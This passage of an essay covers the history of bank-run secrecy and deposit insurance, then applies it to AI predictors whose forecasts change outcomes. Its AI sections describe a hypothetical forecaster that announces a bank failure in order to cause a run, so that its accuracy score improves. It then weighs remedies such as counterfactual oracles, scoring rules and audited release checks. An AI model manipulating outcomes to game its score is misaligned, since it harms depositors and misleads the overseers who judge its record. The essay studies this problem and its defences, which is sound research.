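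President Hoover planned to veto the bill until the Senate majority leader promised that the names would stay confidential unless Congress agreed to release them. Newspapers got the first list anyway on 22 August, less than seven months after the secrecy began. In *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017) say that South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released it on his own initiative. The economist James Butkiewicz says that the Speaker of the House, John Nance Garner, ordered the publication. Four more lists came out by January 1933.

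#### What publication did to the banks

The first list named every borrower in the report Trimble had, which covered loans approved in the last eleven days of July. He did not pick out the weak banks, so the list works a little like an experiment. Anbil (2017), in *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from other banks. An earlier version of that research estimated a 5 to 7 percent loss in the ratio of deposits to assets.

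Named banks were also 52 percent more likely to borrow from the RFC again, according to Anbil and Vossmeyer's study of 325 banks in the Atlanta Fed's district. The study compared them with banks that had borrowed only from the Federal Reserve, which kept its loans secret. The named banks' loans fell by 15.3 percentage points relative to those banks, and their securities by 9.8 points. Losing deposits would explain why the named banks cut lending, sold assets and needed more help. But banks that could borrow from the Federal Reserve had better collateral, so some of the difference may exist because they were stronger to begin with.

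Publication also discouraged banks that had not yet borrowed. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, counted applications from five states. The RFC received an average of 3.45 applications a day from new applicants before the first list appeared and 0.60 afterwards. Fear of publicity probably doesn't account for the whole fall, because nearly 700 institutions had already applied and could no longer count as new applicants. Still, applications dropped sharply in the weeks after the first list, and in September and November 1932 banks repaid the RFC more than they borrowed.

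The effects on lending and failures were smaller than this drop might suggest. Vossmeyer estimates that each $10,000 of RFC help raised a bank's outstanding loans in 1935 by $5,740, and that naming the bank reduced this increase by $319. Naming a bank raised its chance of failure by about half a percentage point. Vossmeyer also identified 218 banks that looked like successful applicants but never applied, of which 37 failed. If all 218 had received loans, their average chance of failure would have been 1.6 percentage points lower, or three or four fewer failures. An earlier study of Federal Reserve member banks by Joseph Mason found that publication had positive effects.

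Disclosure in 1932 seems to have done moderate harm, part of which may have come from the earlier secrecy. People reading the first list didn't know how many other banks had borrowed. By June 1933, the RFC had lent to 44 percent of all American banks. Anbil found that the damage to banks on the early lists faded once later lists named more borrowers. If the RFC had published every loan from the start, depositors might have learned sooner that borrowing was common, but the first banks to borrow would have risked being named before anyone knew this.

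New applications to the RFC rose again, to 1.23 a day, after federal insurance began in 1934. Vossmeyer argues that banks could risk the publicity because insured depositors were less likely to run. That is plausible, but the FDIC was also pressing weak banks to raise capital, and the RFC was the obvious place to get it.

#### Secrecy attracts stronger banks too

Anbil and Vossmeyer's *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* examines which banks kept using the RFC after the leak. Stronger banks tended to leave and borrow only from the Federal Reserve. The banks that stayed went on to hold fewer government bonds relative to their deposits than the banks that left, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. Before the leak, the two groups' accounts had looked much alike.

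This gives secrecy a further advantage in a panic. If sound banks borrow as well as weak ones, a loan is less of a warning sign and more of the banking system gets cash. But the leak was also useful, because weak banks that kept borrowing despite the risk of being named revealed a problem that examiners could not easily have seen in their accounts.

### The best case for keeping secrets

Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton, Bengt Holmström and Guillermo Ordoñez argue in *Banks as Secret Keepers* (2017) that a bank has to hide information to do its job. People can use deposits as money because a dollar is worth the same in any bank, and nobody has to investigate a bank before accepting a payment. If depositors received detailed news about the bank's loans, the value of their deposits would rise and fall with it. Shareholders want a company's share price to reflect the latest news, but someone keeping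 next month's rent in a bank wants the deposit to hold its value whatever the news is.

A simple example shows how secrecy might prevent a run. Suppose a town has ten banks, nine of them strong enough to survive any run. The tenth can pay everyone in full if its depositors wait, but in a run, those who wait get only 70 cents on the dollar. Moving money is enough trouble that depositors do it only if they expect to lose more than 5 cents on the dollar by waiting.

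If everyone knows which bank is weak, its depositors stand to lose 30 cents and may run. If they know only that one bank in ten is weak, the most a depositor can expect to lose by waiting is a tenth of that, or 3 cents. Nobody runs, the weak bank survives, and all the depositors get their money. Like full insurance in Diamond and Dybvig's model, secrecy removes the bad equilibrium without anyone paying for it.

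#### Combined accounts in New York

The New York clearinghouse used something like this method in nineteenth-century panics. Its members normally published their individual balance sheets. In a panic, the clearinghouse replaced these with one combined balance sheet, as Gorton and Ellis Tallman describe in *Fighting Financial Crises* (2018). Depositors could see that the group was solvent but not which members were weak. Anderson and Copeland report in *Information Management in Times of Crisis* (2020) that this stopped runs on some members.

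Unlike police officers and prosecutors, the bankers who made this decision could inspect one another's books. They also lent to weak members, so it is hard to tell how much of the calm came from hiding the figures.

#### Hiding accounts in 1933

Anderson and Copeland found a cleaner test. In March 1933, regulators throughout the country skipped the usual publication of banks' accounts. The federal regulator soon resumed it for national banks, which had to print their figures in local newspapers. New York's state regulator thought depositors were still "panic-stricken" and hid the accounts of state-chartered banks until 1935. Customers in the same area could therefore choose between banks that published their accounts and banks that did not. (Anderson and Copeland could see the hidden figures because a directory for bankers had collected them.)

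Deposits at state and national banks had followed similar paths until then. In 1933 they fell at both, but state banks lost less and held about 4 percent more deposits than they would otherwise have had. Access to Federal Reserve loans does not explain the gap, because state banks had an advantage whether or not they belonged to the Federal Reserve System. A new federal law is also unlikely to have been responsible, because state banks in neighbouring New Jersey did no better than national ones.

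The advantage disappeared in 1934, while the accounts were still secret. Anderson and Copeland attribute this to federal insurance in *The Value of Opacity in a Banking Crisis* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020), though the general recovery could also have contributed. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence we have on how secrecy compares with insurance, because secrecy helped while depositors had money at risk but made no measurable difference once most of them were insured.

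The study measures deposits, so it doesn't show whether the secrecy was good for depositors. Some of the extra 4 percent may have stayed in solvent banks that a run would have damaged, and some in banks that customers would have been right to leave. The banks whose accounts New York hid had also just been allowed to reopen and had an informal government guarantee. Hiding the accounts of unchecked banks would have been much riskier.

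### When silence is bad news

Depositors can draw conclusions from what a bank doesn't publish. In the town with ten banks, a strong bank would like its customers to know it is strong. Suppose five of the nine strong banks publish their accounts. Depositors at the other five then have a one-in-five chance of being in the weak bank and could expect to lose 6 cents by waiting. That is more than they will accept, so they may run on all five. In this example, secrecy works only if someone can stop the strong banks from publishing. New York's regulator and the clearinghouse came close to this by withholding the accounts of a whole group of banks.

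Depositors responded to a similar signal when the government reopened banks in stages after the bank holiday of 1933. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later. The late banks' disadvantage lasted for a decade. The delay deterred depositors without any need for an announcement that these banks were weak, even though some of them were not. The shift in deposits had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered, so the late banks themselves seem to have been the main losers.

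Secrecy can also spread a run to sound banks. If depositors in the example hear that two of the ten banks are weak, but not which two, they could again expect to lose 6 cents by waiting, and they may run on all ten. Publishing the accounts would confine the danger to the two weak banks. Regulators who hide individual banks' figures therefore need the banks to be sound overall and people to believe it. If the banks are weak overall, regulators may have to hide that as well.

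Finally, the example assumed that the weak bank was solvent. If it can repay only 70 cents on the dollar whatever its depositors do, secrecy keeps them from leaving, and the bank may lose more money in the meantime. Insurance can also keep depositors from leaving, but then the insurer pays for the loss. Under secrecy, the loss falls on depositors who might have moved their money if the regulator had told them what it knew.

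### Secrecy for creditors without insurance

Despite these drawbacks, secrecy can still be useful alongside insurance, because insurance covers only some of the people who can run. About 40 percent of American deposits were uninsured in mid-2019, and banks also borrow from uninsured investors. Anderson and Copeland think regulators could still limit these creditors' runs by suppressing information about individual banks in a crisis.

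Keeping information about banks secret would be harder today than in 1933. Large depositors follow banks' share prices as well as their published accounts, and a regulator that suddenly stopped publication would alarm some of the people it wanted to calm. Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses had been in its accounts for months before the run, so regulators would have had to start withholding information long before anyone knew there would be a crisis.

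Keeping emergency loans secret for a time is more practical, but it does not fully reassure banks. The Federal Reserve must now name each borrowing bank about two years after the loan. According to a statement by the law professor Hal Scott, in the year after the 2023 runs, banks with less than $50 billion in assets paid more than the Federal Reserve's lending rate on 48.6 percent of what they borrowed in the federal funds market, where banks lend to each other overnight. For all banks, the figure was 1.6 percent. Fear of looking weak probably explains some of this, though a bank must also have suitable collateral ready to borrow from the Federal Reserve.

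Governments can avoid the need for secrecy if strong banks take help as well. The RFC did this on a small scale when it bought bank shares, and American officials went further in 2008. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, warned the largest banks that the government's capital programme would carry a stigma unless they all took part. With the largest banks in the programme, smaller banks could apply without standing out. But the government then has to put money into banks that may not need it, and depositors learn less about which ones do.

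## Applying the lesson to influential AI predictors

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, but Heitzig (2026) traces the debate back to 1928 in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. He credits Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon with showing in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and still be right. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions.

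Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for predictions that influence what they predict. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would have scored better in the world it produced. It is performatively optimal if it scores best when each prediction is judged in the world that prediction would produce. A probability forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. Forecasts about a bank can have several fixed points, so a developer who rewards accuracy may be rewarding the predictor for choosing one over another.

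### Why a run can improve a forecaster's score

Suppose an AI system announces the probability that a bank will fail this year, and depositors believe it. If it announces less than 30 percent, they leave their money in the bank, and the bank has a 5 percent chance of failing. If it announces 30 percent or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 99 percent chance of failing. A forecast of either 5 percent or 99 percent would therefore be correct if the system announced it.

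A common way to score a probability forecast is by its squared error, (*p* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who announces the true probability *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). The last column of the table assumes that insurance prevents any run, so the risk stays at 5 percent.

| Announced risk | Expected squared error without insurance | Expected squared error with full insurance |
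|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.9311 |

Without insurance, a system that minimizes its error and takes its own influence into account will announce 99 percent. It does this because the outcome of a run is easier to predict than the outcome of an ordinary year, not because it is hostile toward banks. With insurance, that announcement would be very inaccurate, so the same scoring rule leads the system to announce 5 percent.

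Partial insurance might not help. If it made depositors wait to run until the announced risk reached 60 percent, a forecast of 99 percent would still start a run and get the better score. The system would stop gaining from a run only if the bank had more than a 5 percent chance of surviving one.

Real banks often had a much better chance than that. In Correia and colleagues' newspaper data, 46 percent of runs on national banks ended in failure, which gives an expected error of 0.248. A system predicting failures at those odds would score better by keeping depositors calm. But if its users asked it to predict runs instead of failures, it could start a run and predict it with near certainty. The developer's choice of question can therefore determine which outcome scores better.

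#### Forecasts that are not even correct

Rewarding accuracy can also produce inaccurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts bank runs. If it announces a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent. The errors in this table follow from the formula:

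| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which is false. The exaggeration makes the forecast somewhat less accurate, but it raises the score overall by making the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point unless it is at the edge of the range, where some outcome has zero probability.

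#### How a predictor could come to act this way

These results apply to a predictor that accounts for its own influence, which an AI system may not do. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a system trained only on historical data may never learn that its forecasts have effects.

Developers could still produce the same behaviour by accident. Suppose a company tries two versions of its system, each on 100 banks like the one in the first example. One version announces a 5 percent chance of failure for every bank, and about five fail. The other announces 99 percent, and about 99 fail. The second version has a much better record, so a company that keeps the more accurate one will keep the one that caused the runs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, say that a safe design must prevent developers from choosing between versions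 by their errors after release.

An experiment with 201 people shows how a forecaster's record can improve without any gain in skill. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI repeatedly predicted whether participants would take one box or two. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although its method of predicting never changed. The gain came from participants who adapted to an AI that always predicted two boxes. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the AI was getting better. The effect was modest, and the game was artificial.

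Checking the record more closely may not reveal the problem either. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors whose forecasts shape outcomes and are computationally indistinguishable from the truth. He then asks whether such predictors are valuable.

### Keeping the forecast from its audience

The most direct remedy is to withhold the forecast. If the bank in the first example has a 5 percent risk when nobody hears a forecast, withholding it keeps the risk at that level. But a developer who withholds every gloomy forecast also withholds those about insolvent banks. Sending these forecasts privately to a supervisor would preserve some of their value, provided the supervisor acted on them.

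Withholding only some forecasts can also reveal what they are, as in the earlier example where only some banks published their accounts. Suppose a system covers 100 banks and withholds its forecasts for the two it rates as vulnerable to a run. It would also have to withhold 38 harmless forecasts to ensure that only one in 20 missing forecasts meant trouble.

#### Predicting a world in which nobody reads the answer

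Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to publish forecasts without rewarding the AI for influencing anyone. They call it a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. It works as follows:

1. The AI produces an answer.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy.
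3. The rest of the time, the system shuts the AI down with no reward, and people then read the answer.

The AI earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if the answer stayed hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. For example, if a company would have made a profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

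Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world for its readers, because it describes what happens if nobody reads it. How much this matters depends on what would happen without the forecast. In the bank example, the risk is 5 percent if the answer stays hidden, and publishing that figure is harmless. But suppose rumours have already raised the risk to 40 percent. The oracle will correctly report 40 percent, readers will rush to withdraw their money, and the risk will rise to 99 percent. The answer will cause the run even though the AI has no incentive to cause one.

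We may also want a published forecast to turn out wrong, as when a warning that a bank will fail helps save it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of future risks should become "self-negating prophecies", which Merton called suicidal prophecies.

The method is harder to use when there are many forecasters. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if one oracle hides its answer, people must not ask another oracle the same question. Otherwise the first oracle may be predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer. A developer can hide its own system's forecast but usually can't stop depositors from consulting a competitor's.

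Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the AI to a short list of answers that people consider safe. This could stop it from writing a long, manipulative message, but answering "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail might still start a run. They say the worst questions for this design are those where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

### Changing how developers score predictions

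A developer could instead look for a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a rule exists for questions with two outcomes, such as whether a bank will fail. If the developer knows the maximum amount an announcement can move the true probability, they can choose a rule under which the forecast with the best expected score is as close to the true probability as they like.

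The rule works by making accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose a change in the announced probability can change the true probability by the same amount, and the developer wants forecasts to be within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth. Under the paper's formula, the rule would have to weight accuracy about 130,000 times as heavily near two-thirds as near one-half. An AI trained this way might be very poor at predicting events with a probability near one-half.

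Even then, the AI would have a reason to choose one fixed point over another, because the rule gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest, depending on how the developer sets it up. The developer could presumably make it favour the lowest risk of failure, which would solve the problem in the bank example. But the rule would then give the predictor a preference for good news as well as rewarding honesty.

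The method fails for questions with three or more outcomes, such as whether a bank will survive, fail or merge. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can then guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to the truth. In their simulations with five outcomes and a standard scoring rule, the best-scoring forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

Some training methods give the predictor no reason to choose between fixed points. In one, the developer observes the outcome after an announcement, trains the predictor to match it, and repeats. If the first announcement in the bank example is 20 percent, the risk turns out to be 5 percent, and later forecasts stay there. If the first is 40 percent, later forecasts settle at 99 percent. The forecasts are honest and not meant to cause a run, but an arbitrary starting point determines whether the bank survives.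 *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable predictions can even produce the worst possible score once the score accounts for the predictions' effects.

### Choosing among correct forecasts

If several forecasts would be correct, someone could choose between them openly. This is part of the plan for Scientist AI, an AI that would understand the world without having goals of its own, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as pursuing intelligence while limiting an AI's goals and its ability to act.

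Accuracy alone is not enough, because a predictor with influence can make its own forecasts come true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organization behind the project, gives the example of a Brazilian World Cup player who also makes predictions and could ensure that a forecast of defeat came true.

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues separates the predictor from the software that decides what to release. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its forecasts. It learns to treat publication as an action with consequences, so it can answer a question such as "What will the bank's risk be if we announce 5 percent?" The release software looks for forecasts that would still be correct after publication. If several qualify, it chooses among them by rules that people wrote and can audit, such as picking the one with the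 lowest predicted harm.

A second check compares publishing a forecast with saying nothing, and withholds the forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set amount. In the bank example, the log-odds of failure are −2.9 at a risk of 5 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent. If the risk would be 5 percent without a forecast, announcing 5 percent adds nothing to the log-odds and passes the check. Announcing 99 percent adds 7.5, so the software would almost certainly block it.

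This approach handles the basic problem better than a scoring rule, because the choice is visible and the predictor gains nothing from it. But the check assumes that silence is a safe default, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence carries risks need separate analysis. They also acknowledge that many forecasts could each pass the check and still do serious harm together. This could easily happen if a system published slightly worrying forecasts about 50 banks on the same morning.

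Whether the software publishes a forecast also depends on how its designers define harm. An insolvent bank may be certain to fail this year whatever people hear. If the designers define harm as a failure this year, a forecast of failure doesn't raise that risk, so the software will publish it. But if they define harm as a failure this week, the software may withhold the forecast because it would hasten the collapse. A rule meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts would then suppress a true warning.

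Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose forecasts add an unacceptable amount of harm despite the checks. The proof concerns hidden goals in a single predictor and doesn't cover several predictors influencing one another. The paper also sets out requirements for a system that nobody has built yet.

#### Separating the risk of failure from the risk of a run

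Because the system can predict the effects of an announcement, it could also give a supervisor or an emergency lender two forecasts for each bank, one assuming that depositors stay and one assuming that they run. This use is an inference from the design, not part of the original proposal. The bank in the example would get 5 and 99 percent, while a hopelessly insolvent bank might get 99 percent in both forecasts.

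Censors had no reliable way to tell these cases apart. If an AI could tell them apart even moderately well, a central bank would have a better idea of where a loan might save a sound bank. But an AI trained on historical cases would have to learn from evidence that economists still dispute. Publishing both figures would also tell depositors which banks were vulnerable to other depositors' fears.

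#### Reporting a range

Heitzig thinks an oracle should be free to influence people but should have no choice about how. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and gives a fixed rule for calculating the set. In simple cases, the set is a range. It starts at the probability that would result if the oracle refused to answer, and ends at the fixed point that people would reach by asking repeatedly, each time taking the previous answer into account.

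If the bank's risk is 5 percent without an answer, the range shrinks to a single figure, 5 percent. But if rumours have raised that risk to 40 percent, the rule gives a range of 40 to 99 percent. This range omits the better fixed point and itself seems likely to start a run. Heitzig's own example, about a start-up company, has fixed points at 10, 80 and 90 percent. The chance of success without an answer is 40 percent, so the rule finds only the pessimistic fixed point.

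He also offers a version that includes every fixed point, which would give "5 to 99 percent" for the bank. This is even-handed and removes the AI's discretion, but it would be of very little use to a depositor. A fixed rule prevents the AI from steering people toward an outcome it favours, but it doesn't ensure that they reach a good one.

### Bank runs with language-model depositors

Many of these arguments rest on very simple models of how people respond. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) describes a more detailed simulation in which a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the depositors. The simulated banks were Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), First Republic and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors. In every round, depositors saw the bank's finances, the previous round's withdrawals and posts from people they were connected to. They then decided whether to withdraw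 and could write a post.

In the main run of 50 rounds, 81.3 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5 percent of insured ones. SVB failed first, after 30 percent of withdrawals, and First Republic failed at 40 percent. Only 6 percent of the regional bank's depositors withdrew.

The theory of deposit insurance predicts the difference between insured and uninsured depositors, but the difference is weak evidence because the instructions partly produced it. Rajan and Ruaño's printed instructions for their single-bank version tell uninsured depositors that they will probably lose most or all of their money if the bank fails. They also say that depositors are more likely to withdraw if many neighbours are worried. Parts of SVB's and First Republic's decline also followed a script, and the headline percentages come from a single run. The figure for insured depositors looks too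 high, since the FDIC found that fully insured retail customers mostly stayed in 2023.

The simulation is more informative about how fear spreads between banks. Rajan and Ruaño switched different connections on and off and ran each version 20 times:

| Connections in the simulation | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News about SVB reaching First Republic's depositors | 5% |
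| Social networks within each bank | 5% |
| Depositors with accounts at both banks | 20% |
| Shared depositors and social networks | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

The connections together did much more damage than one would expect from the separate figures. Across a larger set of runs, First Republic usually survived if little news spread from SVB, and usually failed once the spread passed a fairly low threshold. Rajan and Ruaño found a similar threshold when they replaced the language model with a simpler formula, so the result does not seem to be specific to one model.

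The simulation uses a language model in place of human depositors, so it doesn't test what happens when people consult an AI forecaster. But if customers of many banks consulted the same forecaster, it would create another connection between them, and these results suggest that an extra connection can matter a lot when others already exist.

Rajan and Ruaño also compared the language model's first-round choices with those of people in a laboratory experiment. The model responded to risk in broadly the same way, but its choices varied less than people's. If many companies let similar AI systems manage their cash, their withdrawals might therefore be more synchronized than those of human treasurers. The experiment is too limited to show how large this effect would be. Rajan and Ruaño recommend that supervisors measure how much banks' depositors overlap socially and include this in stress tests.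 Those tests could also cover companies that rely on the same AI system.

### When could something like insurance work?

The history of deposit insurance suggests five conditions for using a guarantee against a self-fulfilling forecast. These conditions, and their application to the four cases below, are inferences from the banking evidence, not findings of the AI research.

First, much of the harm must come from people's reactions. Second, a good outcome must be available if they react differently, as it is for a solvent bank. Without these two conditions, a guarantee can only move the cost to someone else. Third, someone must be able to keep the promise, which Ohio's private fund could not. Fourth, the loss must be measurable, so that people know what the guarantor will pay. Finally, someone must be able to check the risks that people take once guaranteed, or the guarantee may become as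 expensive as deposit insurance did in the thrift crisis.

| Condition | Bank failure | Fuel shortage | Default or reoffending | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm comes from reactions | Sometimes | Often, if deliveries are normal | Sometimes, through a lender or court | Sometimes, through governments |
| A good outcome is available | If the bank is solvent | If supply meets ordinary demand | For some people | If neither side wants war |
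| Someone can keep the promise | Yes, a government | Only with enough fuel and tankers | For loans, but not for crimes | No |
| Losses are measurable | Yes | Mostly | For loans, but not for liberty or safety | No |
| Someone can check the added risk | Yes, imperfectly | Yes, by inspecting stocks | More easily for loans | Only partly |

#### A bank failure

An AI forecast of a bank failure is the easiest case because deposit insurance already exists. A depositor whose money is fully insured has the same protection whether the warning comes from a newspaper or an AI. The insurance also has the same weak points, mainly large uninsured deposits and companies that fear a delay in reaching their money.

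AI could put more pressure on those weak points. If a widely used system gave pessimistic forecasts for 200 banks at once, depositors might wonder whether the insurer could cope with them all. The system might also forecast that the insurance fund would run out of money. As with the doubts about Latvia's fund, the best answer would be a government promise to cover any shortfall.

#### A fuel shortage

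Suppose a region has a million cars with 50-litre tanks that are half full on average. Its filling stations hold 15 million litres and receive 5 million a day, as much as drivers normally use. An AI then forecasts a shortage, and every driver decides to fill up that day. They need 25 million litres, but the stations can supply only 20 million, so the pumps run dry even though deliveries never fell.

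This resembles a run on a solvent bank, except that a government can't create fuel the way it can create money. In the example, it could prevent the shortage by releasing 5 million litres from a reserve, if it had enough tankers to deliver them the same day. Drivers who knew about the reserve would have less reason to hurry.

Rationing could help without extra fuel. If each driver could buy only 15 litres, sales would be 15 million litres and the stations would have 5 million left. But like a bank's suspension of withdrawals, rationing hurts people with urgent needs, and news that it is coming may start the rush.

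If a refinery closes and deliveries really fall to 2 million litres a day, the forecast is a useful warning. People need to drive less, and a promise of normal supplies would discourage them from doing so. A reserve could cover the gap for a while, but it wouldn't replace the refinery.

#### A person's default or reoffending

A forecast about one person can cause the outcome it predicts, even without a crowd. Suppose a borrower wants $10,000 for three years and can afford to repay $330 a month. If a lender's AI predicts a low risk of default, the lender charges 6 percent interest, the monthly payment is $304, and the borrower repays the loan. If the AI predicts a high risk, the lender charges 20 percent, the payment is $372, and the borrower defaults, so either forecast would have been right.

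The lender could break this link by setting the interest rate without using the score. A government guarantee could make that affordable by covering some of the losses on borrowers who would have defaulted whatever their interest rate. The guarantor would then need to check that lenders hadn't become careless, which is the usual moral hazard problem. Someone would also have to pay for the loans that the score had correctly identified as bad.

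Lenders could find out how much their scores cause defaults by ignoring the scores for a small random group of applicants. As with the hidden answers in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the forecast could not affect the result. Comparing applicants who had the same score but paid different rates would show how many of the extra defaults the rates caused.

Forecasts of reoffending are harder to deal with. If a court detains someone because of a high risk score, that person may lose their job or home and become more likely to offend after release. The police may also watch people with high scores more closely and so arrest them more often, even if they behave no differently from anyone else. Those arrests would then seem to confirm the score.

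Insurance cannot return time spent in detention or guarantee a victim's safety, so changing how the court uses the forecast is more promising. A high score could lead to help with housing or work instead of longer detention, so that acting on the forecast makes it less likely to come true. The trade unions in Merton's example ended a similar self-fulfilling prophecy when they admitted Black workers.

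But some people with high scores will commit serious crimes whatever help they receive, and a court that ignores the score may leave others in danger. Randomly ignoring scores to test them is also much harder to justify here than for a small loan. Courts could start with decisions where a mistake in either direction would do little harm.

#### A war

A forecast of war could lead a government to attack first. Suppose its leaders rate the harm of being attacked while they wait at 100, the harm of striking first at 60, and the harm of peace at zero. They will strike first if they think the chance of being attacked is above 60 percent. If both governments reason this way and believe an AI that forecasts a 70 percent chance of attack, each has reason to attack, and the forecast comes true. If the AI forecasts 20 percent, both wait.

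Nobody can compensate a country for a war the way the FDIC compensates a depositor. Allies can promise to help defend it, which may deter an attack, but they can't undo the losses if war comes anyway. The promise could also encourage the protected country to take more risks.

Governments can still reduce the advantage of striking first. If better shelters and dispersed forces reduced the harm of being attacked from 100 to 70, leaders in the example would strike only if they thought the chance of an attack was above 86 percent. If the harm fell to 60 or less, no forecast would give them a reason to strike first. This would work like full deposit insurance, but only if the other side could see that the preparations were defensive.

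Withholding a forecast of war is easier to justify than withholding one about an insured bank, because no guarantor protects the people who might act on it. But silence could leave a country unprepared for an attack that was already coming. Warning one government privately is also risky, because the other may notice its preparations and think it is about to attack.
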